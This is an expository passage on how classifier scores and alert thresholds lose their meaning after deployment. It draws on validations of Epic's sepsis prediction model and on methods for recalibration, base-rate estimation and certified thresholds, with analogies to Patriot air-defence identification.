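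### What a score of 6 is supposed to mean

Epic Systems sells the records software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each vital sign, laboratory result and other entry in the record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It updates the score about every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who headed the University of Michigan's clinical AI committee, describes the score in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* as the percent chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours.

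Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert (MedCity News, 2021). Epic suggests a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan chose 6. If the score is a true percentage, choosing 6 implies, by the cost formula, that missing a case is about 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

### The Michigan validation

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and others at Michigan published a test of the model on their own patients. Dai and Pratte (2021), in *External validation shows Epic Sepsis Model is a poor predictor of sepsis*, summarise the results for 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis developed in 7% of the stays. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool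 less accurate than claimed*.

The 12% precision can't be compared directly with the 6% threshold, because the score refers to the next six hours and the 12% counts sepsis at any later point in the stay. According to Healthcare Innovation, if staff had checked a patient every time the score reached 6, they would have needed 109 checks to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. That is a chance of 0.9%, or about 1.4% over six hours if the risk was spread evenly. A score of 6 or more should mean a chance of at least 6%, so by the researchers' definition of sepsis, the scores above the threshold were at least four times too high.

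*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how much the alerts added to what doctors already knew. The study used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. It kept the threshold at 6 and changed only which of the model's predictions counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Precision | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
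| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, an alert was about as useful as picking a patient at random. Antibiotic orders are one of the model's inputs, so a doctor who suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics raises the patient's score. The alert that follows partly reflects the doctor's suspicion. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced a similar problem with the missing IFF reply.

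### More alerts from fewer patients

In April 2020, nurses at Michigan reported more sepsis alerts than they could handle, and the hospital switched the alerts off. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts there and at 23 other hospitals. They applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital, allowed at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The figures are daily averages for the week starting on the given day.

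| Days from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals were cancelling planned operations at the time, which sent their healthiest patients home. This alone raises the share of patients with an alert, and it seems to explain the whole increase in the week starting on day 7, when the number of alerts had not risen. If every patient who left by day 21 had no alert, the share would have been 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients), but it was 21%. Because departures cannot add alerts, the 410 extra alerts per day must have come from new patients or from higher scores among the rest.

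### Sicker patients or a different meaning

One explanation is that the new patients were sicker. More than a quarter of those in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Under this explanation, the mix of patients changed, but a patient with a given set of readings was as likely to have sepsis as before. The other is a concept shift, in which the same readings came to indicate a different likelihood of sepsis. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) favour this second explanation for Michigan in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They describe the alerts as "spurious" and write that the pandemic altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis, since the virus causes fever too.

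The alert counts fit both explanations. If 12% of the 953 daily alerts before the pandemic were right, they included 114 real cases. If precision stayed at 12%, the 1,363 later alerts included 164 real cases. If all the extra alerts were false, there were still 114 real cases, and precision fell to 8%. Telling these apart requires knowing how many of the flagged patients had sepsis, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Singh was an author of both the letter and the later paper, which leaves open the question that the letter treats as settled.

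The answer also depends on what counts as sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found that 28% of patients admitted with SARS-CoV-2 to five Massachusetts hospitals had sepsis associated with the virus. In the first months of the pandemic, a third of the patients with this sepsis died. An alert could correctly identify sepsis in such a patient when no bacterial infection was present. Many hospitals have built their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, and the antibiotics used to treat it do not work against a virus.

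Even a perfectly calibrated score might have needed a new threshold that spring. If an alert leads to less useful treatment, a miss does less harm, and if nurses are overstretched, a false alarm does more. Both changes raise the threshold given by the formula that weighs misses against false alarms. Michigan's decision to pause the alerts may have been sound, but it is therefore weak evidence that the score had lost its meaning.

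### Calibration over ten years

The pandemic was a sudden change, but researchers have also compared clinical models' predictions with outcomes over ordinary years. Most found that calibration worsened while the models continued to rank patients about as well. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, used admissions to US veterans' hospitals to compare seven kinds of model, which predicted either hospital-acquired kidney injury or death within 30 days. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) report in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that the kidney injury models, built on patients from 2003, still had an AUC of about 0.75 in 2012. But the share of patients with kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

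A falling base rate explains why the two measures diverge. It multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, here about 0.79, so a risk of 10% becomes 8% and the order of the patients stays the same. The base rate was not the only cause of the drift. All seven kinds of model drifted, but random forests (which average many decision trees) and neural networks drifted less than most of the regressions. For deaths, these two types were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients. For kidney injury, the differences between the models grew when the links between the inputs and the outcome changed. This is a limited point in favour of machine learning, because Davis still recommends routine checks for every type of model.

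EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, and researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, partly because patients were older, while actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. A surgeon who refused to operate above a fixed predicted risk would have turned away more and more patients whom the hospital could have treated safely.

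Drift can also begin within months. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems for 18 to 24 months after a large healthcare organisation deployed them, with models and thresholds unchanged. The study measures calibration by a slope that is 1 for calibrated scores and below 1 for scores too close to 0 and 1. For example, doubling all the logits of a calibrated network gives a slope of 0.5.

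| System | AUC before use, in months 0–5, and later | Calibration slope before use, in months 0–5, and later |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk estimated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

A slope of 0.69 alone means that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a true chance of about 82%. The sepsis system's slope had fallen well below 1 while its AUC had barely changed, so a manager who watched only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. The system that used scans is a partial exception, because its ranking also got considerably worse. Changes in the patients' age and other characteristics had little to do with the drift, which was more closely associated with missing or late data, such as laboratory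 results that had not arrived when the computer calculated the score. This is only a correlation across four systems, but it is plausible and resembles the Gettysburg's trouble with missing IFF replies.

### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic disputed the Michigan validation, and much of the disagreement is about how to define sepsis. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but thought billing codes were too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals. A score can be well calibrated for one definition and poorly calibrated for another, so a hospital needs to know which definition its threshold refers to.

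In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's Emily Barey answered questions about a more favourable study from MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system, in which the warnings reached clinicians before symptoms became obvious. The two findings are compatible because an alert can speed up treatment for some patients even if seven in eight alerts are false. However, faster treatment does not make the score a probability.

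Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the validation appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version came out in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, uses a clinical definition of sepsis and is trained on data from each hospital's own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

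Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each health system, they found the threshold score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Precision at that score |
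|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the original everywhere. When set to catch the same 60% of cases, the original model had a precision of only 7% to 14%. But the same threshold does not work equally well at every hospital. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, even though both had adapted the model to their own patients.

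Some of that spread is harmless, because a model that ranks patients less well should give its true cases less extreme scores. The last column is more worrying. If the scores were percentage chances, precision would be at least as high as the threshold, but it was lower in all four systems. The gap is tiny at Michigan but 12 points at Emory and 15 at MetroHealth, the two systems with the best ranking. A hospital can still use such a score to decide whom to check first, but a manager should not read 37 as a 37% chance. The 2026 paper describes the score only as reflecting risk.

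As with Patriot, the result depends on the unit of counting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated the same version at a threshold of 25 and reported a precision of 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per individual prediction. A nurse who responds to every alert would therefore see about 24 false alerts for every true one.

### Feedback on a ward and in combat

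A hospital soon learns whether an alert was right; in Kopanitsa's study, sepsis outcomes reached the records within 3 to 14 days. Hospital records also cover patients who never triggered an alert, which let the Michigan researchers count the cases the model missed. An air-defence crew may have no such record of aircraft it did not fire on, and if it fires at a false track, there is no target wreckage to identify.

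Hospitals also have far more cases than the Patriot system did. In the last week of the count, the 24 hospitals produced 1,504 alerts a day. If 12% were right and the alerts were independent, checking one day's alerts would have estimated their precision to within about two percentage points. The 11 Patriot engagements of 2003 were consistent with a friendly-fire share anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

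Hospital outcomes are also imperfect evidence, because alerts can change them. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, a correct warning looks like a false alarm, as Van Calster and colleagues point out. The 2026 validation counted a patient as a sepsis case only if a clinician had taken cultures and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompted both could make the patient more likely to be counted as a case. Sepsis rates in the four health systems stayed at their historical levels after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

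Nobody on a ward disguises symptoms to keep a score below the threshold, though payment rules do affect how often hospitals record sepsis. The coronavirus changed what a fever meant, but not in response to the alerts. An enemy, however, can work out what an air-defence classifier labels harmless and imitate it. The hostile aircraft that gain most from this are those that would otherwise have scored above 90%, so even a crew that has last month's outcomes may find them a poor guide to the next raid.

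## Methods for keeping a threshold's meaning after deployment

When a classifier has drifted, an engineer can recalibrate its scores or move the threshold. Both methods require labelled cases from the new conditions or, in their place, an assumption about what has changed.

### Recalibrating the scores

Guo and colleagues describe the usual recalibration methods, all of which leave the classifier itself alone. With two classes, two of them work on z, the gap between the logits:

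temperature scaling: new gap = z / T

Platt scaling: new gap = a × z + b

A computer picks the T, or the a and b, that make the labelled outcomes most probable. Isotonic regression fits a step function instead of a formula of this kind. The steps never go down as the raw score rises, and within that limit they stay as close as possible to the observed frequencies.

Suppose an engineer has 100 labelled aircraft, 20 at each of five raw scores. The best fit is T = 2.06 for temperature scaling, and a = 0.87 and b = −0.73 for Platt scaling.

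| Raw score | Hostile, of 20 | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8 (40%) | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 12 (60%) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 10 (50%) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 15 (75%) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 18 (90%) | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

All three methods convert a raw score of 0.9 to about 75%, but a 90% threshold falls at a raw score of 0.989 with temperature scaling, 0.967 with Platt scaling and 0.95 with isotonic regression. Temperature scaling has only one number to adjust, so it cannot fit both ends of this table well. Isotonic regression fits the data more closely, including its random variation. Its threshold is based on 20 aircraft, 18 of them hostile, a result that would not be surprising if the true share were only 72%. Flexible methods therefore need more labelled cases, especially near the threshold.

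Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled cases and all later cases come from the same distribution. If the distribution changes, the benefit of calibration shrinks or disappears, as it did for temperature scaling on corrupted images.

### Estimating a new base rate without labels

Labels take time, but unlabelled tracks arrive at once. If only the base rate has changed, they are enough to estimate it. Moreo reviews the methods, of which the simplest is the adjusted count. Let h be the share of hostile aircraft that the classifier flagged in its original test and f the share of harmless ones. Then

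new base rate = (share of all tracks flagged now − f) / (h − f)

If the hit rate h is 90%, the false-alarm rate f is 10% and the classifier now flags 18% of tracks, the new base rate is (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 10%. The engineer can put this rate into the odds correction. Another method estimates the new base rate and corrects the scores together. It corrects every score using the old base rate as a first guess, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate settles.

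Both methods assume that each class looks the same as before, and the adjusted count is fragile when hostile aircraft are rare. Suppose only 1% of tracks are hostile and the share of harmless aircraft flagged has risen from 10% to 11%. The formula then gives a base rate of 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. With 1,000 tracks, the estimate also has a sampling margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points either way. An air-defence crew could collect more tracks, but a raid may change the proportion of hostile aircraft before it has enough.

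Podkopaev and Ramdas show how to extend a statistical guarantee to a new base rate by reweighting the old labelled cases. The guarantee is exact if the engineer knows how much more or less common each class has become, but holds only in the limit of very large samples if the engineer has to estimate this.

Covariate shift requires different weights. Moreo describes a method that trains a second program to tell old cases from new ones, then gives more weight to the labelled old cases that resemble the new ones. In the earlier example, where two kinds of aircraft share a score of 0.9, weighting the less often hostile kind by 1.6 and the other by 0.4 gives the correct 85% at the new site. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of aircraft that is missing from the old data.

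The engineer therefore has to know which shift has occurred, but unlabelled data may not be enough to tell. Moreo proves that calibrating a classifier, estimating the base rate and predicting the classifier's accuracy on new data are equivalent problems: a perfect solution to one would yield the other two. Estimating the base rate is thus not an easy alternative to calibration.

### Calibration only near the threshold

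For an order with one fixed threshold c, the scores need to be right only there. Flores and colleagues state the condition as follows:

P(hostile | score > c) > c and P(hostile | score < c) < c

Taken literally, this condition concerns the average over all aircraft above the threshold. The crew in the earlier example would meet the first half of it, even though a fifth of its shots were at aircraft with only a 0.60 probability. A commander who wants every shot to be justified needs the condition to hold at each score, including those just above c.

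Flores and colleagues add that an uncertain base rate widens the range of scores in which calibration matters. For a classifier calibrated at a base rate of 50%, a true 90% probability that an aircraft is hostile corresponds to a score of 0.973 if a fifth of aircraft are hostile and 0.994 if a twentieth are. A crew that expects a base rate between these two needs accurate scores from 0.973 to 0.994. This range is narrow, and few test cases may fall inside it.

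### Certifying a threshold

Another approach tests the threshold directly instead of interpreting the score. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) introduced it for neural networks. The engineer chooses a limit on the error rate among cases above the threshold, and a small acceptable chance that the true rate exceeds that limit. For each candidate threshold, the engineer counts the labelled cases above it and the errors among them, then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. This bound, called the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate at which there would be only, say, a 5% chance of seeing that many errors or fewer.

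Suppose harmless aircraft must make up no more than 10% of those a crew engages, and the commander accepts a 5% chance of certifying a threshold that breaks this limit. The engineer fixes the candidate thresholds in advance and tests them from strictest to loosest, stopping at the first failure.

| Threshold | Labelled aircraft above it | Harmless among them | Upper bound on the error rate | Result |
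|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 1 (1.7%) | 7.7% | Pass |
| 0.97 | 120 | 5 (4.2%) | 8.6% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 180 | 12 (6.7%) | 10.6% | Fail |
| 0.90 | 260 | – | – | Not tested |

The crew gets a threshold of 0.97. The observed error rate at 0.95 was also below the 10% limit, but 180 cases are too few to rule out a true rate above it. If the first candidate had failed, the system would have had to abstain and leave every decision to somebody else.

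Because the thresholds are tested in a fixed order, the chance of a wrong certificate stays at 5% however long the list is. The procedure can issue a wrong certificate only if it passes the first threshold that breaks the limit, and it stops if that threshold fails the test. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) states that this guarantee holds even if the error rate doesn't rise steadily as the threshold falls.

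Testing candidates in any order requires more labelled data. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) divided the 5% allowed chance of a false certification among 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. To certify a 5% error limit, each combination then needed at least 171 accepted images without a mistake, compared with 59 for a single test. With 1,000 labelled photographs, the best-performing score still let the classifier answer 85% of new images, and about 2% of those answers were wrong. With 250, no threshold could be certified for two of the five scores.

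A certificate of this kind covers the average error above the threshold. In the worked example, 60 aircraft scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and seven of them (12%) were harmless. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a program that approves image classifications as resistant to small alterations. With a tolerance of 12%, the approvals were wrong about 10 to 11% of the time just above the threshold and 0.1% of the time among the top tenth of scores.

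Some methods offer a weaker guarantee, that the error rate will meet the limit on average over all the labelled samples an engineer might have drawn. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) compares both kinds of guarantee on ImageNet and finds that the weaker one permits less cautious thresholds. A commander has only one labelled sample, so the stronger guarantee seems worth the more cautious threshold.

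### Certificates under new conditions

The bound is valid for cases drawn from the same population as the labelled ones. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) used small photographs to set thresholds with a 15% error limit. The limit held almost exactly on new photographs from the same collection, but error rates rose above it when they corrupted the images. Thresholds with a smaller permitted chance of a wrong certificate stayed within the limit longer because they were stricter.

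A threshold can also make a classifier withhold answers on bad images, but the answers it still gives may be unreliable. In *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), a program listed every class whose score passed a threshold set on clean ImageNet photographs. When contrast was reduced the most, it listed nothing for 76% of images, and its lists for the other 24% contained the right class at most about a fifth of the time.

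Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested certified thresholds for programs that detect cars in laser scans of a road. In one case they certified a threshold in clear weather with a limit of 10% wrong detections, then applied it to scans made in rain. The average share of wrong detections per scan rose from 9% to 17%. The AUC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so an engineer who monitored only this measure of ranking would have missed the increase in wrong detections. Even before the threshold was applied, the rain scans contained more wrong detections, and these were spread differently over the scans.

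In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare for changes in the inputs after deployment. Their system uses language models to choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a news story. It certifies a separate threshold for each condition for which it has labelled cases, and assigns each new input to the condition whose examples it most resembles in the network's internal representations. If an input resembles none of them, the system treats it as unknown and applies the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on ordinary data and the other on two sets of deliberately different tasks.

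Saeed and colleagues set a limit of 10% wrong answers and ran 27 tests on shifted data for each of two models. The error rate exceeded the limit in four tests with the smaller model and six with the larger one. Sorting inputs into known and unknown made almost no difference, since the threshold for unknown inputs was rarely the stricter one. Applying the stricter threshold to every input reduced the failures to three with the smaller model and two with the larger one. With the larger model, the system then answered 53% of shifted inputs instead of 60%. The researchers found this simpler rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. They state that no guarantee is possible for a kind of shift that is new to the system.

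The smaller model never exceeded the 5% limit on shifted data, because it answered nothing. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) call a certificate for such a system "vacuously safe" and also require the system to answer a guaranteed minimum share of questions. They prove that guaranteeing both is impossible in general, even with more data, when the engineer knows only a limit on how much more common any input may have become. In their test on real questions, with calibration data from one collection and new questions from another, their method refused to issue a certificate.

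### Drift alarms and relabelling

Because a certificate can stop being valid without warning, Saeed and colleagues also tested alarms that need no labels. Some tracked the model's confidence or the distance of inputs from familiar examples. The best of these detected nearly every switch to a new kind of task within about a dozen inputs, but they almost never detected a change in base rate, because each input still looked normal. An alarm that compared the mix of predicted labels in a window of 50 inputs with the usual mix caught 95% of base-rate changes with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 inputs. It also gave false alarms in 6% and 10% of the runs without a change, respectively.

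Those changes in the mix were large. Suppose the hostile share of air tracks rises from 1% to 5% and a perfect classifier labels 50 tracks. An alarm that goes off at three hostile labels would catch the rise 46% of the time, and it would have a 1.4% chance of going off if the share had stayed at 1%. A longer window would do better but take longer to fill.

Saeed and colleagues' system switches to its stricter threshold after an alarm. On a set of knowledge questions that the smaller model often got wrong with high confidence, the switch reduced the share of runs that exceeded the 10% limit from 98% to 44%. With the larger model, the share fell only from 100% to 84%, and on one other task the switch made the results worse. Since an alarm can't show what a score now means, it is a good reason to collect labels.

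In scheduled relabelling, staff establish the truth about a random sample of flagged cases at regular intervals, such as monthly, without waiting for an alarm. The outcome depends heavily on what the sample has to prove. Suppose the error limit is 10% and staff label 100 flags a month. If the threshold stays in use until a sample proves that the error rate is above the limit, a system with a true error rate of 15% will pass more than half of its monthly checks. If the threshold stays in use only when each month's sample proves that the error rate is below the limit, that system will fail almost every check, but a sound system with an error rate of 5% will also fail in 56% of months. Patel and Jung avoid this by allowing a third outcome, "not determined", after which the engineer collects more data.

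Repeated checks also raise the risk of issuing at least one wrong certificate. If the risk is 5% per check, it may reach up to 46% over twelve independent checks. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) offers a guarantee that stays valid as labelled cases accumulate, however often the engineer checks. Under distribution shift, though, the guarantee requires the engineer to know how to weight the old cases. Pooling them without the right weights could hide the drift that the checks are meant to find.

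Small samples can also produce a poor certificate. Saeed and colleagues retrained their models on new tasks and certified new thresholds on 160 labelled cases each. On financial news, the smaller model then answered only five of 400 questions and got two wrong.

### Handing cases to people

Cases usually go to human review when the threshold has no certificate or their score falls below it. The number of these cases can jump when conditions change. With a 10% limit, the larger model of Saeed and colleagues left about 7% of ordinary inputs unanswered, but 40% of shifted ones. An office that normally reviews 700 of 10,000 cases would then have to review 4,000, and reviewers miss more when they are hurried.

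Review also takes time that a crew may not have. If nobody can examine a track before a missile arrives, abstaining means holding fire, which has the same consequences as failing to detect the missile. Patel and Jung make the same point about detecting cars, since a vehicle's route planner never receives the correct detections that the threshold rejects. The thresholds they could show to meet a 1% limit after conditions changed kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A policy of abstaining when in doubt therefore needs a limit on how often the system may abstain and a plan for who decides instead.

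### How many labelled cases a 99% claim needs

The most favourable evidence for a threshold is a sample without any errors. If the true error rate is α, the chance that n independent cases contain no error is (1 − α)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below α, this chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

To claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of flags are right, a reviewer must check 299 flags and find no errors. If one flag is wrong, the required sample rises to 473. A 90% claim requires only 29 flags with no errors. For a sample without errors, the required size is roughly 3 divided by the error rate the claim allows.

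These have to be flagged cases whose true identity somebody has established. The next table shows how many tracks a system would have to watch to collect them, assuming it flags 90% of hostile aircraft and nothing else.

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Tracks needed for a 90% claim | Tracks needed for a 99% claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 320 | 3,300 |
| 1% | 3,200 | 33,000 |
| 0.1% | 32,000 | 330,000 |

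In Iraq in 2003, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 99% of engagements were correct would have required 299 engagements without an error, which would have taken almost three years of war at that pace.

Certifying the rate of false labels instead is no quicker, even though friendly flights are far more common. With nine missiles per 41,000 sorties, 99% of missile labels can be right only if the system mislabels at most one sortie in about 450,000. Showing that takes about 1.35 million sorties without a mistake, again almost three years' worth. Test ranges and simulations can supply hostile cases much faster, but a certificate based on them applies only to the range or the simulator.

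The cases must also be independent. Scans from one drive show the same cars in the same weather, so Patel and Jung count whole recordings instead of scans. The rain data in their final test contained about 400 scans from only nine to twelve recordings. If the scans were independent, 400 would probably be enough for a 1% limit, but at the confidence level the researchers chose, even a 10% limit needs 36 recordings. When they counted recordings, only five of their 240 comparisons gave a definite answer. Similarly, fifty radar tracks from one raid may be closer to one independent case than to fifty.

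### Calibrated probabilities or a good ranking

Researchers disagree about whether a threshold needs calibrated scores. Jaeger and colleagues argue that it does only when someone has to interpret the scores. Otherwise, an engineer can take any score that ranks cases well, find the cut-off that meets the error limit on labelled data, and apply it. They question what a practitioner could conclude from an expected calibration error of 0.11, whereas a certified cut-off comes with a definite guarantee.

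Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how far real classifiers that can abstain fall short of an ideal one, which would accept all its correct answers before any wrong ones. Recalibration did little to close the gap, because it seldom changes the order of the cases. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves that applying a strictly increasing function to a single score can't change which case scores highest. Only a better classifier, or a score that draws on more information, can improve the ranking.

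With three or more classes, however, temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher score, which may help to explain why Rabanser and Papernot found conflicting results in earlier studies. Suppose the top class in one image leads a single rival by a logit gap of 1, and the top class in another leads each of five rivals by 4. Their scores are 0.73 and 0.92. Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes these to 0.62 and 0.60, which reverses the order.

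Flores and colleagues argue for calibrated probabilities. A doctor who has them can adapt a decision when the costs or the base rate change, whereas a cut-off has the old costs and base rate built into it. In the worked example, about 96% of the aircraft above the certified threshold of 0.97 were hostile. If the labelled data had a base rate of 10% and the real rate falls to 1%, that share drops to about 68%. An engineer with calibrated scores can calculate a new threshold once given the new base rate, but one with only a ranking and a cut-off has to collect new labelled cases first.

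Experiments by Saeed and colleagues add evidence against relying on ranking alone. They compared the model's highest probability with a score that also accounted for the number of options and the lead over the runner-up. The two ranked errors almost equally well within each task, and the researchers certified both thresholds in the same way. Yet with the smaller model, the plain probability exceeded the 10% limit in 15 of 27 tests, while the richer score exceeded it in five. With the larger model, the counts were five and three. The researchers suggest that a given probability means something different when there are four options than when there are 77. A single threshold works across several conditions only if a score means roughly the same thing in all of them, which is a form of calibration.

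Jaeger and colleagues are right that a good ranking and a certified cut-off are enough to control the average error under a single stable condition. A commander who wants each shot to be at least 90% certain also needs to know how often the classifier is correct just above the cut-off, which requires calibration in that narrow range. An engineer can provide both the calibration and the certified cut-off by recalibrating on one set of labelled cases and certifying the threshold on another.
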